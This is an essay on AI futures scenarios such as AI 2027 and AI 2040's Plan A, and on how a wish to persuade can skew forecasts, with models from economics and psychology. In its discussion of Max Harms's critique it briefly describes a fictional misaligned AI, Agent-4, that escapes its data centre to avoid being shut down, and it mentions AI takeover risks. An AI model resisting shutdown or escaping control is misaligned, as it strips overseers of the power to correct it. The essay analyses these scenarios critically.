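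Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he and his colleagues were trying to guess what would happen. He said they hoped people would draw lessons from the story but did not write it "with any particular lesson in mind". Similarly, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, apparently from a team member, lists the group's priorities as being correct, then explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience, then perhaps reaching particular powerful groups.

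AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland why a forecast should have two endings if accuracy came first. Lifland gave three reasons. The team wanted to show what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. It worried that a single ending would make people think it was more confident of extinction than it was. It also thought two endings would appeal to a wider range of readers by showing that it took both outcomes seriously.

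Lifland was speaking 16 months after publication and said he was trying to remember the main reasons, so his account may be incomplete. Only the first reason is about learning something from the exercise, while the other two are about the impression the scenario makes. Wanting readers to see that the writers are unsure is an honest aim, and it serves accuracy if the impression is right. But two endings of similar length suggest that the outcomes are about equally likely, and the team thought the race ending was more likely.

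### A green button and a red button

There is a good case that *AI 2027* works as advocacy, whatever its writers intended. Readers who reach October 2027 find a green button for the slowdown ending and a red one for the race ending. Everyone dies in the race ending, while in the slowdown the US "centralizes compute and brings in external oversight", as the AI Futures Project's summary puts it, and life gets much better. The story includes a president, a vice president and a committee with a vote to cast, so White House officials can easily imagine taking the slowdown's steps themselves. Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a 2026 podcast about *AI 2040*.

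The text supports part of this charge. The layout pushes readers towards slowing down, and the writers prefer that choice. The red and green buttons also show readers which choice is meant to be right before they read either ending.

It is harder to argue that the slowdown ending promotes the measures it describes. One of the eight takeaways on the summary page is that a small group with total control over superintelligence could seize total power, and the slowdown ending creates such a group. By 2029 wealth inequality has soared, a superintelligent surveillance system watches everyone, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee will ever give up its power. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power", neither of which sounds like a good ending. An advocate for centralised control would have made it look safer. The talks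 of December 2027 also fail, which an advocate for a treaty would not have written.

So AI 2027 argues for slowing down when there are warning signs, but offers little support for how its characters do it. A busy official who reads the summary and remembers the colours could easily miss the difference, and may conclude that the government should merge the leading AI companies, even though the summary gives reasons to fear such a merger.

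### Is the slowdown ending realistic?

Max Harms makes the opposite complaint in his review for MIRI, which gives his own views, not the institute's. He calls the race the only realistic path of the two and says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to exercises in hope, and has written one himself, but he wants authors to label them clearly.

Some of Harms's objections are about Agent-4. He expects it to have read *AI 2027*, to see that a committee might shut it down, and to escape from its data centre beforehand. The scenario suggests that a misaligned AI has little reason to escape when people already trust it. Harms replies that the slowdown ending is the reason. This is a strong reply, because the slowdown works only if Agent-4 is still there to be questioned and switched off. The team seems to have recognised this. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When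 Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a story that drops the assumption that OpenBrain simply shuts Agent-4 down, and gives the company two strong American competitors only a month behind.

Harms also expects any country that goes back to weaker models to be overtaken. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does lose its lead, but recovers it with computing power taken over from its rivals. Its margin is small, since in February 2028 its best model speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. Harms finds the calm American election even less believable. He expects the president to seek a third term and cooperation to break down. In the scenario, committee members keep the election fair, some out of principle and some because they fear whistleblowers.

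The team partly agrees with him. It calls its own assumptions optimistic, and Lifland accepts that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown than it should expect to. The remaining dispute is partly about labelling. The heading of the closing note describes the scenario as "a forecast, not a recommendation", but the slowdown is a best guess about how things could go well rather than a plain forecast. The note does explain this, but it comes at the very end of a long story.

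Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, and Jessica Dai disliked the contrast between the two endings. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang says it flattens the future into "very extreme binaries", with human extinction or expansion across the galaxy depending on whether a vote goes 6–4 or 4–6. She wished the team had pointed out where people could change the course of events. The story has several such places. In August 2027, for example, China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The story covers this in one sentence, though it could have been another branch point.

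Huang and Dai also could not tell what the writers wanted people to do, which is odd for an advocacy document. According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that recommendations would follow later and would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. Huang asked why the team had not waited and published the scenario and the recommendations together. Her question is fair, because for more than a year the slowdown ending was the most detailed picture of success the team had published, even though the team had said it did not endorse that ending.

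### How 20 points can look like 100

Harms thinks the slowdown ending is too good to be true. That would support the charge of advocacy, which is that the ending makes slowing down look too attractive. If the hopeful ending is improbable, showing it as the result of the vote makes the vote look more powerful than it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team believes catastrophe is 70% likely if the committee races and 50% likely if it slows down. The team writes one ending for each choice, and only the race ends in catastrophe. Readers then see slowing down reduce the risk from 100% to 0%, although the team believes it would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points.

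It may help to imagine 100 possible futures that the authors consider equally likely. If slowing down never causes a catastrophe that racing would have avoided, their beliefs divide the futures like this:

| Number of futures | If the committee races | If it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 20 | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| 30 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

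The vote changes the outcome in only 20 of the 100 futures, and both published endings come from those 20. In 50 others, alignment is too hard or politics too hostile for a short delay to help. In the remaining 30, the AI would have been safe enough without a delay.

This could change what someone decides. An official who believes that slowing down would let China take the lead might accept that only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 30 percentage points. She would vote to slow down after reading the two endings, but to continue if she knew what the authors believed. The contrast can also work against the authors' own cause. An official who already favours slowing down might think that the vote settles the matter and stop pressing for a treaty, even though the risk is still 50%.

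How misleading the contrast is depends on what its writers believe. If they put the risk at 95% after racing and 5% after slowing, they think the choice changes the risk by 90 percentage points, and two opposite endings give a fair picture. The AI Futures Project gives no such figures at the point where the story splits, so readers can't tell how much its two endings exaggerate the difference. The team couldn't write a more robust slowdown, which suggests that it saw a large risk on that side too.

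### Other endings it could have written

The simplest remedy is to print two probabilities of catastrophe beside the choice, one for each way the vote could go. Each would be the probability of a broad result, such as humans losing control by 2035, not of the whole story. Lifland says the authors disagreed about how likely things were to go well after slowing down, but they could have given a range or a figure for each person. They put numbers on equally uncertain matters elsewhere, such as how much faster or slower AI might improve during 2027 than it does in the story.

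Authors can also write a slowdown that fails. *AI 2027* would have needed little new material to do this. The committee could vote to slow down, Safer-4 could pass all its tests, and the researchers could find out too late that the tests were wrong. This ending would show that delay does not guarantee safety, and that it matters how long the delay lasts and what people do with it. It would also have shown readers what the team learned from its abandoned drafts.

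A race that ends well is harder for worried authors to write, and may be more useful for that reason. The AI Futures Project describes one way the race in AI 2027 could end well. The main story assumes that by 2027 the leading AIs no longer reason in English. If they still do, the team says, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". OpenBrain could then vote to continue, spot the problem in Agent-4's reasoning a month later and fix it. If authors believe such an ending has a 30% chance, leaving it out hides a large part of their forecast from readers, even if they think racing is reckless and worry that the ending would encourage it.

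More endings take more work, and readers may not finish them. Without probabilities, they can also look equally likely, as the five British scenarios can. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he hoped for a tree of scenarios by different people, which would make it hard to mistake any one for a certainty. His team held a contest to encourage this, but it drew only about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful visions of technology, avoided contrasting a good ending with a bad one. Its *AI Pathways* describes two plausible futures, each with its own tensions and trade-offs, and recommends neither. That approach suits a choice between two attractive directions, but it would be a poor fit for a choice that might kill everyone.

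### Three warnings and one hopeful path

South Africans had used a different arrangement in 1991–92, during the negotiations to end apartheid. Twenty-two people from across politics, business, trade unions and universities met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Cape Town, with Adam Kahane of Shell as facilitator. They wrote four short scenarios for the next ten years and published them in a newspaper supplement.

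Three of the four scenarios were warnings. In Ostrich, the white government hides from reality and the negotiations fail. In Lame Duck, the parties reach a settlement, but the transition drags on under a government too weak to act. In Icarus, a popular new government takes over quickly and spends far more than it can afford, and the economy crashes. Only Flight of the Flamingos ends well, with a slow start and then growth that includes everyone.

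The team openly preferred the Flamingos scenario, so the set was partly advocacy, and Icarus in particular was a warning about economic policy to the people who expected to govern next. But each bad ending follows from a different failure: the parties don't reach a settlement, the transition isn't quick and decisive, or the new government's policies aren't sustainable. A settlement prevents Ostrich but not the other two failures, so the set doesn't suggest that one decision would save the country.

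The team's members also disagreed about a great deal, and all of them had to accept each story as plausible, which made it harder to write a warning that served only one side. *AI 2027* received comments from many people who disagreed with its writers, but the writers alone decided what went in.

The Mont Fleur scenarios, like *AI 2027*, gave no probabilities, so readers could not use them to judge how much a quick settlement would improve the country's chances. But their structure would suit the story of Agent-4 well. In one ending, the committee would ignore the warning signs; in a second, it would slow down but fail to solve alignment in time; and in a third, it would solve alignment and then keep power for itself. The hopeful ending would require the committee to avoid all three failures. The AI Futures Project had already written the first ending. It had also described the other two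 dangers, but inside its slowdown ending, where a reader who has just pressed the green button is least likely to be looking for them.

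## Writing a scenario to recommend a policy

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, another long story, which contained the recommendations it had kept out of *AI 2027*. Four of its six authors had worked on the earlier story. Thomas Larsen led the work and had the final say on its content. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives (Hamamoto, 2026), he had earlier founded an organisation that campaigns for AI safety.

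In the story, companies are on course to build superintelligence around 2030. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a deal to China, which accepts. Companies declare their AI chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and all training of new models stops.

Training resumes in 2030 under an agreement that most of the world has joined. Governments make almost all AI research public, so outsiders can see how companies train each model, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. America and China also make their new data centres easy to destroy by building them near each other's territory, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapses, each country can quickly reach the other's data centres, and the owner would rather destroy its chips than let its rival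 take them. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments keep it at that level while researchers work on alignment. In 2040 governments start handing power to AIs and let progress towards superintelligence resume.

### What the authors recommend and what they predict

The AI Futures Project treats the implementation of Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, puts this a little differently in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says America "makes only good choices" and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when it suits them.

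The deal of 2029 fits both versions of the rule. The president's offer is a recommendation, while China's acceptance is a prediction about how its leaders would respond. The authors argue that those leaders would accept because they also fear social disruption and uncontrolled AI, and because an enforced tie would be an improvement in a race they are losing. Someone who thinks China is not losing can dispute the prediction without taking a view on whether the president should make the offer.

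In 2032, real GDP grows by about 50%, a prediction from the authors' own economic model. The US government also starts paying every American adult a dividend, worth $45,000 in the first year, out of fees on computing power and robots. The authors recommend paying the dividend and predict that the government could afford it. People in other countries get an average of $1,200. Hamamoto reports that the authors don't consider this fair and call it "a concession to political reality". The smaller figure is therefore a guess about what American politics would allow, even though the story's American leaders are supposed to choose well.

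The line between exploration and advocacy is hardest to find in an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while in use. American regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, so they want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and in the AI Futures Project's words, "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

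The phone call happens after the deal is in place, so under the authors' rule it is a prediction. But one of the two men on the call is the American president, and the story assumes he has good judgement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, asks whether the authors forecast that such bargaining would produce wise decisions or only hope so. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to give the deal, and that even a loose one would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't tell readers whether the phone call is a forecast or a hope.

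The rule works poorly here because Plan A takes more than ten years of decisions, so a prediction about 2036 depends on good choices in 2031 and 2034. The deal also has to last. In the comments on the AI blogger Zvi's survey of reactions, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply apparently from the team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040 at about 50%. The main story shows the deal surviving, so even if governments sign it, the later chapters cover only roughly half of the likely outcomes by that estimate.

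The date in the title is neither a recommendation nor a firm prediction. Alexander says the AIs begin their final push to superintelligence soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should give them until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe. Zvi says the authors would prefer a slower handover. Richard Ngo, who helped improve drafts of the scenario, calls it an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two, though this doesn't help people who read only the scenario.

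### Plan A and its rivals

The authors present Plan A alongside four other courses America could take from 2029. Kokotajlo explained these to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026. Plan D is to race as fast as possible. Plan C gives up a few months of America's lead to work on safety, and Plan B does the same but also sabotages China's AI projects to lengthen the lead. Plan S shuts down frontier development.

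Hamamoto reports the figures from a supplement in which Eli Lifland compared the plans. Lifland split Plan C in two, using C+ for a version with domestic regulation. The outcome columns give his median estimates if America attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' views on whether the plan will happen.

| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
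|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland gave no figures for Plan S, and the authors counted its odds under "Other". They have some sympathy for it and think it might be better than Plan A. But they worry that a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then restart with less safety research done.

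All five authors rated Plan D the most likely, with estimates ranging from Lifland's 25% to Larsen's 50%. Kokotajlo has since raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20%, according to Lawfare's host, who said the change followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies said governments should be able to slow development. His earlier figures agree with the ranges in the table, but his new figure for Plan A is outside them.

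These columns are easy to mix up. Hamamoto first reported 42% as the plan's chance of success, and later corrected this to Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if America tries the plan. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is better than Plans B to D.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project presented its recommendations in a story instead of an ordinary policy paper partly to test them. In this test, which it calls scenario scrutiny, authors try to write a plausible, detailed account in which their policy makes the world better, and see where they get stuck. At each step they ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better for themselves by acting differently. If someone could, the authors must write that change into the story or explain why it doesn't happen.

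*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which AI Futures Project published while working on the scenario, lists weaknesses in policy proposals that writing a scenario can expose. Some proposals have almost no content. A call for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" sounds good until its supporter has to write down who does what. Others depend on a bad analogy. Proposals to retrain workers draw on earlier waves of automation, when retraining helped, but in a scenario about AGI, office workers retrain for manual jobs just as AI researchers are solving robotics. People who want America to beat China to AGI often haven't thought about what it would do with a one-year lead.

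A policy can also miss the main problem. Suppose Congress had made AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the threat of a lawsuit would change little when OpenBrain, with a rival two months behind, has to decide what to do about Agent-4. The group accepts that someone more worried about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which liability works. Scrutiny can't settle which story is more realistic, but it shows what the two sides disagree about.

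Asking about incentives reveals a gap in the invented law on insurance calls. In a story where the law succeeds, a woman with a complicated flood claim rings her insurer in 2029 and soon speaks to a person. But the insurer loses money on each such call, so it would employ as few people as the law allows, and she would wait for hours. The author therefore has to add a limit on waiting times to the proposal.

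The group's best example comes from its own draft, in which it wanted America and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI better than the best human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. So it put a crash programme to develop verification earlier in the story, and says this changed its real policy priorities too.

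This is good evidence that writing a story can improve a plan. But an author can fix an inconsistency in a few paragraphs even when the fix depends on equipment that a government would still have to build. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not yet exist, and core work on them is behind schedule or has not started. Cost need not be a great obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at a few billion dollars, far less than companies spend on data centres. But lack of time could be one, because the deal in the story begins in 2029.

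Detailed work may also have made the six authors less optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt, who later became one of them, had sketched an earlier set of lettered plans, in which Plan A meant strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover under that plan at 7%. *AI 2040* puts the risk under its own plan at between 19% and 30%. This is only weak evidence, because the two plans differ and much happened in AI between the two estimates.

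The group acknowledges the method's drawbacks. A story follows one path and can't easily show how confident its authors are, because readers don't want to be told that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AI. Readers argue about details that don't matter to the policy, and busy officials want a list of points instead. Authors can skip over things they don't understand, or grow overconfident because they have imagined one future in such detail. The group recommends footnotes and supplements, outside reviewers, and policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

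### What one success story can prove

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a plausible story in which a policy works isn't enough to show that the policy is good. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a builder who has no blueprint, but a blueprint alone isn't enough reason to hire the builder.

If the story is sound, it shows that the policy could work, but not how likely it is to work. The authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening. If a deal then has a 50% chance of lasting to 2040 in good condition, the chance that governments both make the deal and keep it is between 1.5% and 7.5%. That is no reason to drop the plan, since people buy fire insurance against smaller risks. But a reader who finishes the story thinking it could well happen is overestimating its chances.

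The story also can't show that Plan A is better than its rivals, because a good writer could write a convincing story in which a rival plan succeeds. The story's authors disagree widely about Plan D. Hamamoto reports one set of estimates in which Kokotajlo gives racing a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and Greenblatt gives it 55%. By Greenblatt's estimate, a story in which America races and keeps control would describe the more likely outcome of racing.

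*AI 2040* describes the rival plans in much less detail than Plan A. Its chapters on Plans C and D follow events until just before the intelligence explosion, then refer readers to the endings of *AI 2027*. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that nobody has publicly gamed out a competing plan in nearly as much depth. He asks for scenarios about several of them, including an indefinite halt and an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The case for Plan A over the others therefore rests on Lifland's estimates and the arguments behind them. The story supports those estimates only by showing that one version of Plan A is coherent.

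The choice of which plan to campaign for depends on how much probability a campaign could move, as well as on how the outcomes rank. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk of a takeover by 0.47 points, while moving it to C+ lowers the risk by 0.20. Domestic regulation would be the better cause if the same effort could move about two and a half times as much probability towards it. That seems quite possible, because Congress can regulate American companies without China's consent.

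The authors do consider some ways Plan A could fail, such as aggressive cheating by China or regulators approving an unsafe AI. Kokotajlo would like to go further and have officials play war games. He told Lawfare about a game the Japanese played before the Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans hid a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans did not know the attack was coming. That officer's job was to beat the plan, whereas in a written scenario the people who recommend the policy also decide what its opponents do.

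### Would governments do it, and would it go so well?

Zvi's collection of reactions begins with the complaints that America would never do this and that China wouldn't either. Kokotajlo replies to the first that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Zvi adds that ideas can look hopelessly naive until a crisis makes them normal, citing the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020. This is a fair defence of having a plan ready, but it works less well for a plan that must survive ordinary politics for a decade after the crisis. Friedman's strongest point is that inspectors can find out whether a country is complying but can't give it a reason to continue as its leaders and relative power change.

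The scenario's account of China's motives is harder to defend, because it is meant to predict what China would do. The critique of the deal notes that China already leads in batteries, robots and electricity, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. It also asks why either country would let a rival cripple its economy when the deal has no milder procedure for settling disputes. The authors accept that their account of China's motives weakens if China catches up, but say America would then have more reason to want a deal. That supports the recommendation, but the prediction that China agrees in 2029 still depends on its leaders believing they are losing.

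Other critics think Plan A makes things too easy once the deal is signed. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Hamamoto, doubts that there is any realistic scenario with 50% growth in a year "that isn't really science fantasy". The usual reply is that the policy would still make sense with slower growth. This is largely right, because an AI can be dangerous before it makes everyone rich. But the huge dividend helps to explain why voters accept the loss of most jobs and why governments stay in the deal. Slower growth would shrink the dividend but might also slow the job losses, so it is hard to say whether the deal would be weaker. Alexander, who is less bothered by these chapters than the critics are, calls the middle of Plan A a "pleasant fantasy".

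Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to the format because he thinks this kind of preparation "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says the plan does the opposite by letting governments learn as they go. The team later softened the reply's tone and withdrew two claims. Both sides have a point, because even a flexible policy looks fixed when a story shows only one way it could unfold.

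Many critics disagree mainly about whether superintelligence is coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that people who expect it soon and people who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology live in "totally incompatible worldviews". He is unsure which group is right. If AI does remain an ordinary technology, Plan A would impose large burdens for almost no benefit. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without a deal, and nothing that happens in the story after 2029 can test that assumption.

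Writing for American policymakers also affected the content. According to Alexander, the authors moved a discussion of how to share out the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement to avoid putting those readers off. This didn't harm the forecast, but their emphasis on a race with China may have. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they wanted to meet Washington "where they are", and that Ngo might be right that this strengthens a harmful idea. He also possibly regrets that nothing important happens in the plot until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious regulation at home would realistically come first and make a deal easier.

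He did not say that the first choice had caused the second, but a story designed for people who worry about China will naturally put China at the centre. If this was an error, it also went uncorrected through months of scenario scrutiny. In August the group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

### The fight over a neutral energy scenario

The AI Futures Project cites as one precedent *Net Zero by 2050*, a 2021 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA's analysts worked backwards from the goal of an energy system that adds no net carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by 2050. In their scenario, the world needs no new oil and gas fields beyond those already committed as of 2021. Campaigners often quoted this as a call to stop drilling, but the IEA claimed only that new fields would be unnecessary if demand for oil and gas fell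 as fast as it does in the scenario.

The IEA publishes its net zero scenario in the annual *World Energy Outlook* alongside scenarios based on government policy. The Stated Policies Scenario includes measures that governments have adopted and some that they have formally proposed, while the Current Policies Scenario includes only those already in force. The agency calls none of these scenarios a forecast. Publishing them together makes advocacy easier to spot, because readers can see how far the policy-based scenarios fall short of the net zero target.

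But it matters a great deal which scenario readers take to be the most likely future. The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario after its 2019 edition, and Stated Policies became the usual baseline. In recent editions, that baseline showed oil demand peaking by about 2030. Republicans in Congress and supporters of the oil industry complained that the agency was passing off hopes about climate policy as the expected future. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States would leave the IEA unless the agency reformed.

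That November the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario. Oil demand in that scenario grows to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050, while under Stated Policies it still peaks around 2030. Environmental groups accused the IEA of giving in to the Trump administration.

Both sides wanted their preferred scenario to count as the neutral one, but defenders of Current Policies wanted the fewest judgements about policy, while their opponents wanted the most realistic ones. Defenders could say that Current Policies requires no guesses about which promises governments will keep. Opponents could reply that governments change their energy policies all the time, so it is strange to expect them to stop for 25 years. Even in Current Policies, the IEA's analysts still had to judge how fast people would take up new technology, and they chose to be cautious.

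Scenario writers make a similar choice when they describe what will happen by default. In *AI 2040*, the default is Plan D, in which the president promises light regulation and companies race at nearly full speed. By Lifland's estimates, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 47 percentage points higher under Plan A than under Plan D. But by August, Kokotajlo gave Plan D only a 20% chance of happening. If America is going to regulate its companies anyway, the fairer comparison is with C+, and Plan A's advantage falls to 27 points.

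## How the aim to persuade can distort a forecast

An author can distort a forecast by selecting material that is true but one-sided. For example, an author who wanted to make Plan A look good could compare it only with an unregulated race and leave out domestic regulation, while reporting every number honestly. An author can also misreport a probability, giving 30% while believing 20%, or sincerely report a belief that months of work on a story have inflated. The last two problems need different remedies because only the author who misreports knows what the number should be.

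### Shading a probability

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a trade union is campaigning for a law that would let insurance customers speak to a person. The union's researcher believes there is a 20% chance that AI errors will delay more than 10,000 flood claims in 2029. If she reports 20%, she will score 0.64 if the delays happen and 0.04 if they don't, so her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

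If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who cares only about her Brier score therefore does best by reporting what she believes.

The researcher also wants the law to pass, and a higher number helps. Let b stand for how much she values influence and λ (lambda) for how much she cares about accuracy. She gains bq from influence and loses λ(q − p)² through inaccuracy. She should raise q until a tiny further increase would cost as much as it gains, which happens when b = 2λ(q − p). Her best report is therefore:

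q* = p + b/(2λ)

With p = 0.20, λ = 1 and b = 0.20, she reports 0.30. Her expected Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17.

Reporting a number slightly different from what she believes loses little accuracy, because the loss grows with the square of the gap. Moving from 20% to 21% adds 0.002 in influence and loses 0.0001 in accuracy. Even if she cared ten times as much about accuracy, she would still report 21%. The shift is also the same size whatever she believes, so it proportionally distorts forecasts of unlikely events the most. With the original values, she would report a belief of 2% as 12%, six times as high.

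If a forecaster repeatedly gives a 30% chance to events that happen 20% of the time, critics would struggle to catch her. They would need roughly 60 to 80 independent forecasts before the gap looked like more than bad luck, and few scenario authors make that many.

### When readers know about the pull, and when they don't

Readers who know b and λ can subtract ten points from the researcher's 30% and recover her real belief. Inflating her forecast then gains her no influence, but if she reported an honest 20%, readers who expected inflation would still subtract ten points and think she believed 10%.

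Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found this trap in a more general model, in which misreporting has some downside for a well-informed sender. The sender almost always overstates the truth and the receiver allows for it, but some information is still lost at the top of the scale. In the union example, a researcher who believes 92% and one who believes 98% would both like to add ten points, but neither can go above 100%, so readers can't tell them apart.

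Kartik's main example is brokerage analysts, whose forecasts drive clients' decisions about which shares to buy. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations when their own firm does business with the company. The more an analyst's pay depends on accuracy, the more the analyst loses by inflating a recommendation. In Kartik's model, reports come close to the truth as that loss grows without limit.

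Readers of AI scenarios seldom know how strongly an author feels the pull of influence. They may see a report of 30% and not know whether it comes from an advocate who believes 20% or a neutral forecaster who believes 30%. The effect depends on what they assume:

| What readers assume about the author | How they read 30% | Error if an advocate wrote it | Error if a neutral forecaster wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
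| Neutral | 30% | 10 points too high | None |
| Advocate | 20% | None | 10 points too low |
| Equally likely to be either | 25% | 5 points too high | 5 points too low |

Hidden advocacy also harms forecasters with no cause to promote, because suspicious readers discount their numbers. The same scenario can reach both specialists, who may discount its figures, and newspaper readers, who may take them at face value. Kartik describes other economists' models in which some receivers naively believe what they are told, and senders inflate their claims in those models too.

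In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender who faces no penalty for misreporting in effect reports only a range. A forecast about 2040 comes close to this case, since its author may wait 14 years for a score.

Suppose an author wants readers to believe a probability ten points above the author's own estimate, and readers start out thinking that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Readers can't trust a precise figure, because if they did, the author would add ten points to it. But they can trust the author to say whether the probability is "below 30%" or "above 30%", which they would read as 15% and 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. An author whose estimate is exactly 30% wants readers to think 40%, which is equally far from both midpoints. An author with a lower estimate therefore prefers to say "below", and one with a higher estimate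 prefers "above".

No finer set of ranges works with a ten-point bias, and even this set fails with a 25-point bias. So when a campaigner gives a 73% chance of something nobody can check for decades, readers should probably take the figure to mean only "fairly likely".

### Selecting what readers see

Selecting evidence can sway even readers who know exactly what the author is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full result of his investigation, but he decides whom to question and which tests to order.

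Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, and a perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing a test that is positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who tests positive then has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. The prosecutor has said nothing false, and the judge knows why he chose that test.

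This doesn't make her right more often, though. She would have been right in 70 cases out of 100 if she had acquitted everybody. Now she is right about the 40 people she acquits and about 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

Scenario authors make similar choices when they decide which experts to consult or which risks to model. A team that wants support for a pause in AI development could commission a study using a method that catches every sign of danger but often produces false alarms, and then report the results in full.

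Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't hide a result once it is known, but scenario authors often can. Suppose a team plays ten war games, three end in catastrophe, and it describes only those three. Readers who assume the team played only three games will be badly misled, though those who know about the other seven can allow for them. A count of how the AI Futures Project's games ended would help readers judge how typical the story in *AI 2027* is.

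Selection doesn't affect a Brier score. The union's researcher could report her honest 20%, then spend 30 pages on flooded families and one line on the shorter average wait for everyone else. Her forecast would be as accurate as she could make it, but many readers would still come away thinking the probability was much higher. A good forecasting record is therefore evidence against shading but is little help in detecting selection.

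### Coming to believe the story

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely, because one more thing has to happen. But the detail can make the story feel more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this effect in experts as well as lay people. One of their experiments took place at a forecasting congress in July 1982. According to the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, the subjects were 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes.

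One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. People judged the longer scenario more than three times as likely, although it describes only one of the ways in which relations could break down.

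Each analyst saw only one of the statements, so no individual contradicted himself. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a breakdown that the first group overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the story was useful to its readers. Scenario writers can fairly claim this benefit, but they still have to give the story a lower probability than the broader event. Taken together, the two groups' estimates gave the story the higher probability.

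The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenarios as a remedy for narrow thinking. He had experts work through detailed possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. The probabilities of futures that exclude one another should not add up to more than 100%, but after these exercises the experts' totals were well above that. The most flexible thinkers did worst, apparently because they could imagine a convincing path to almost anything.

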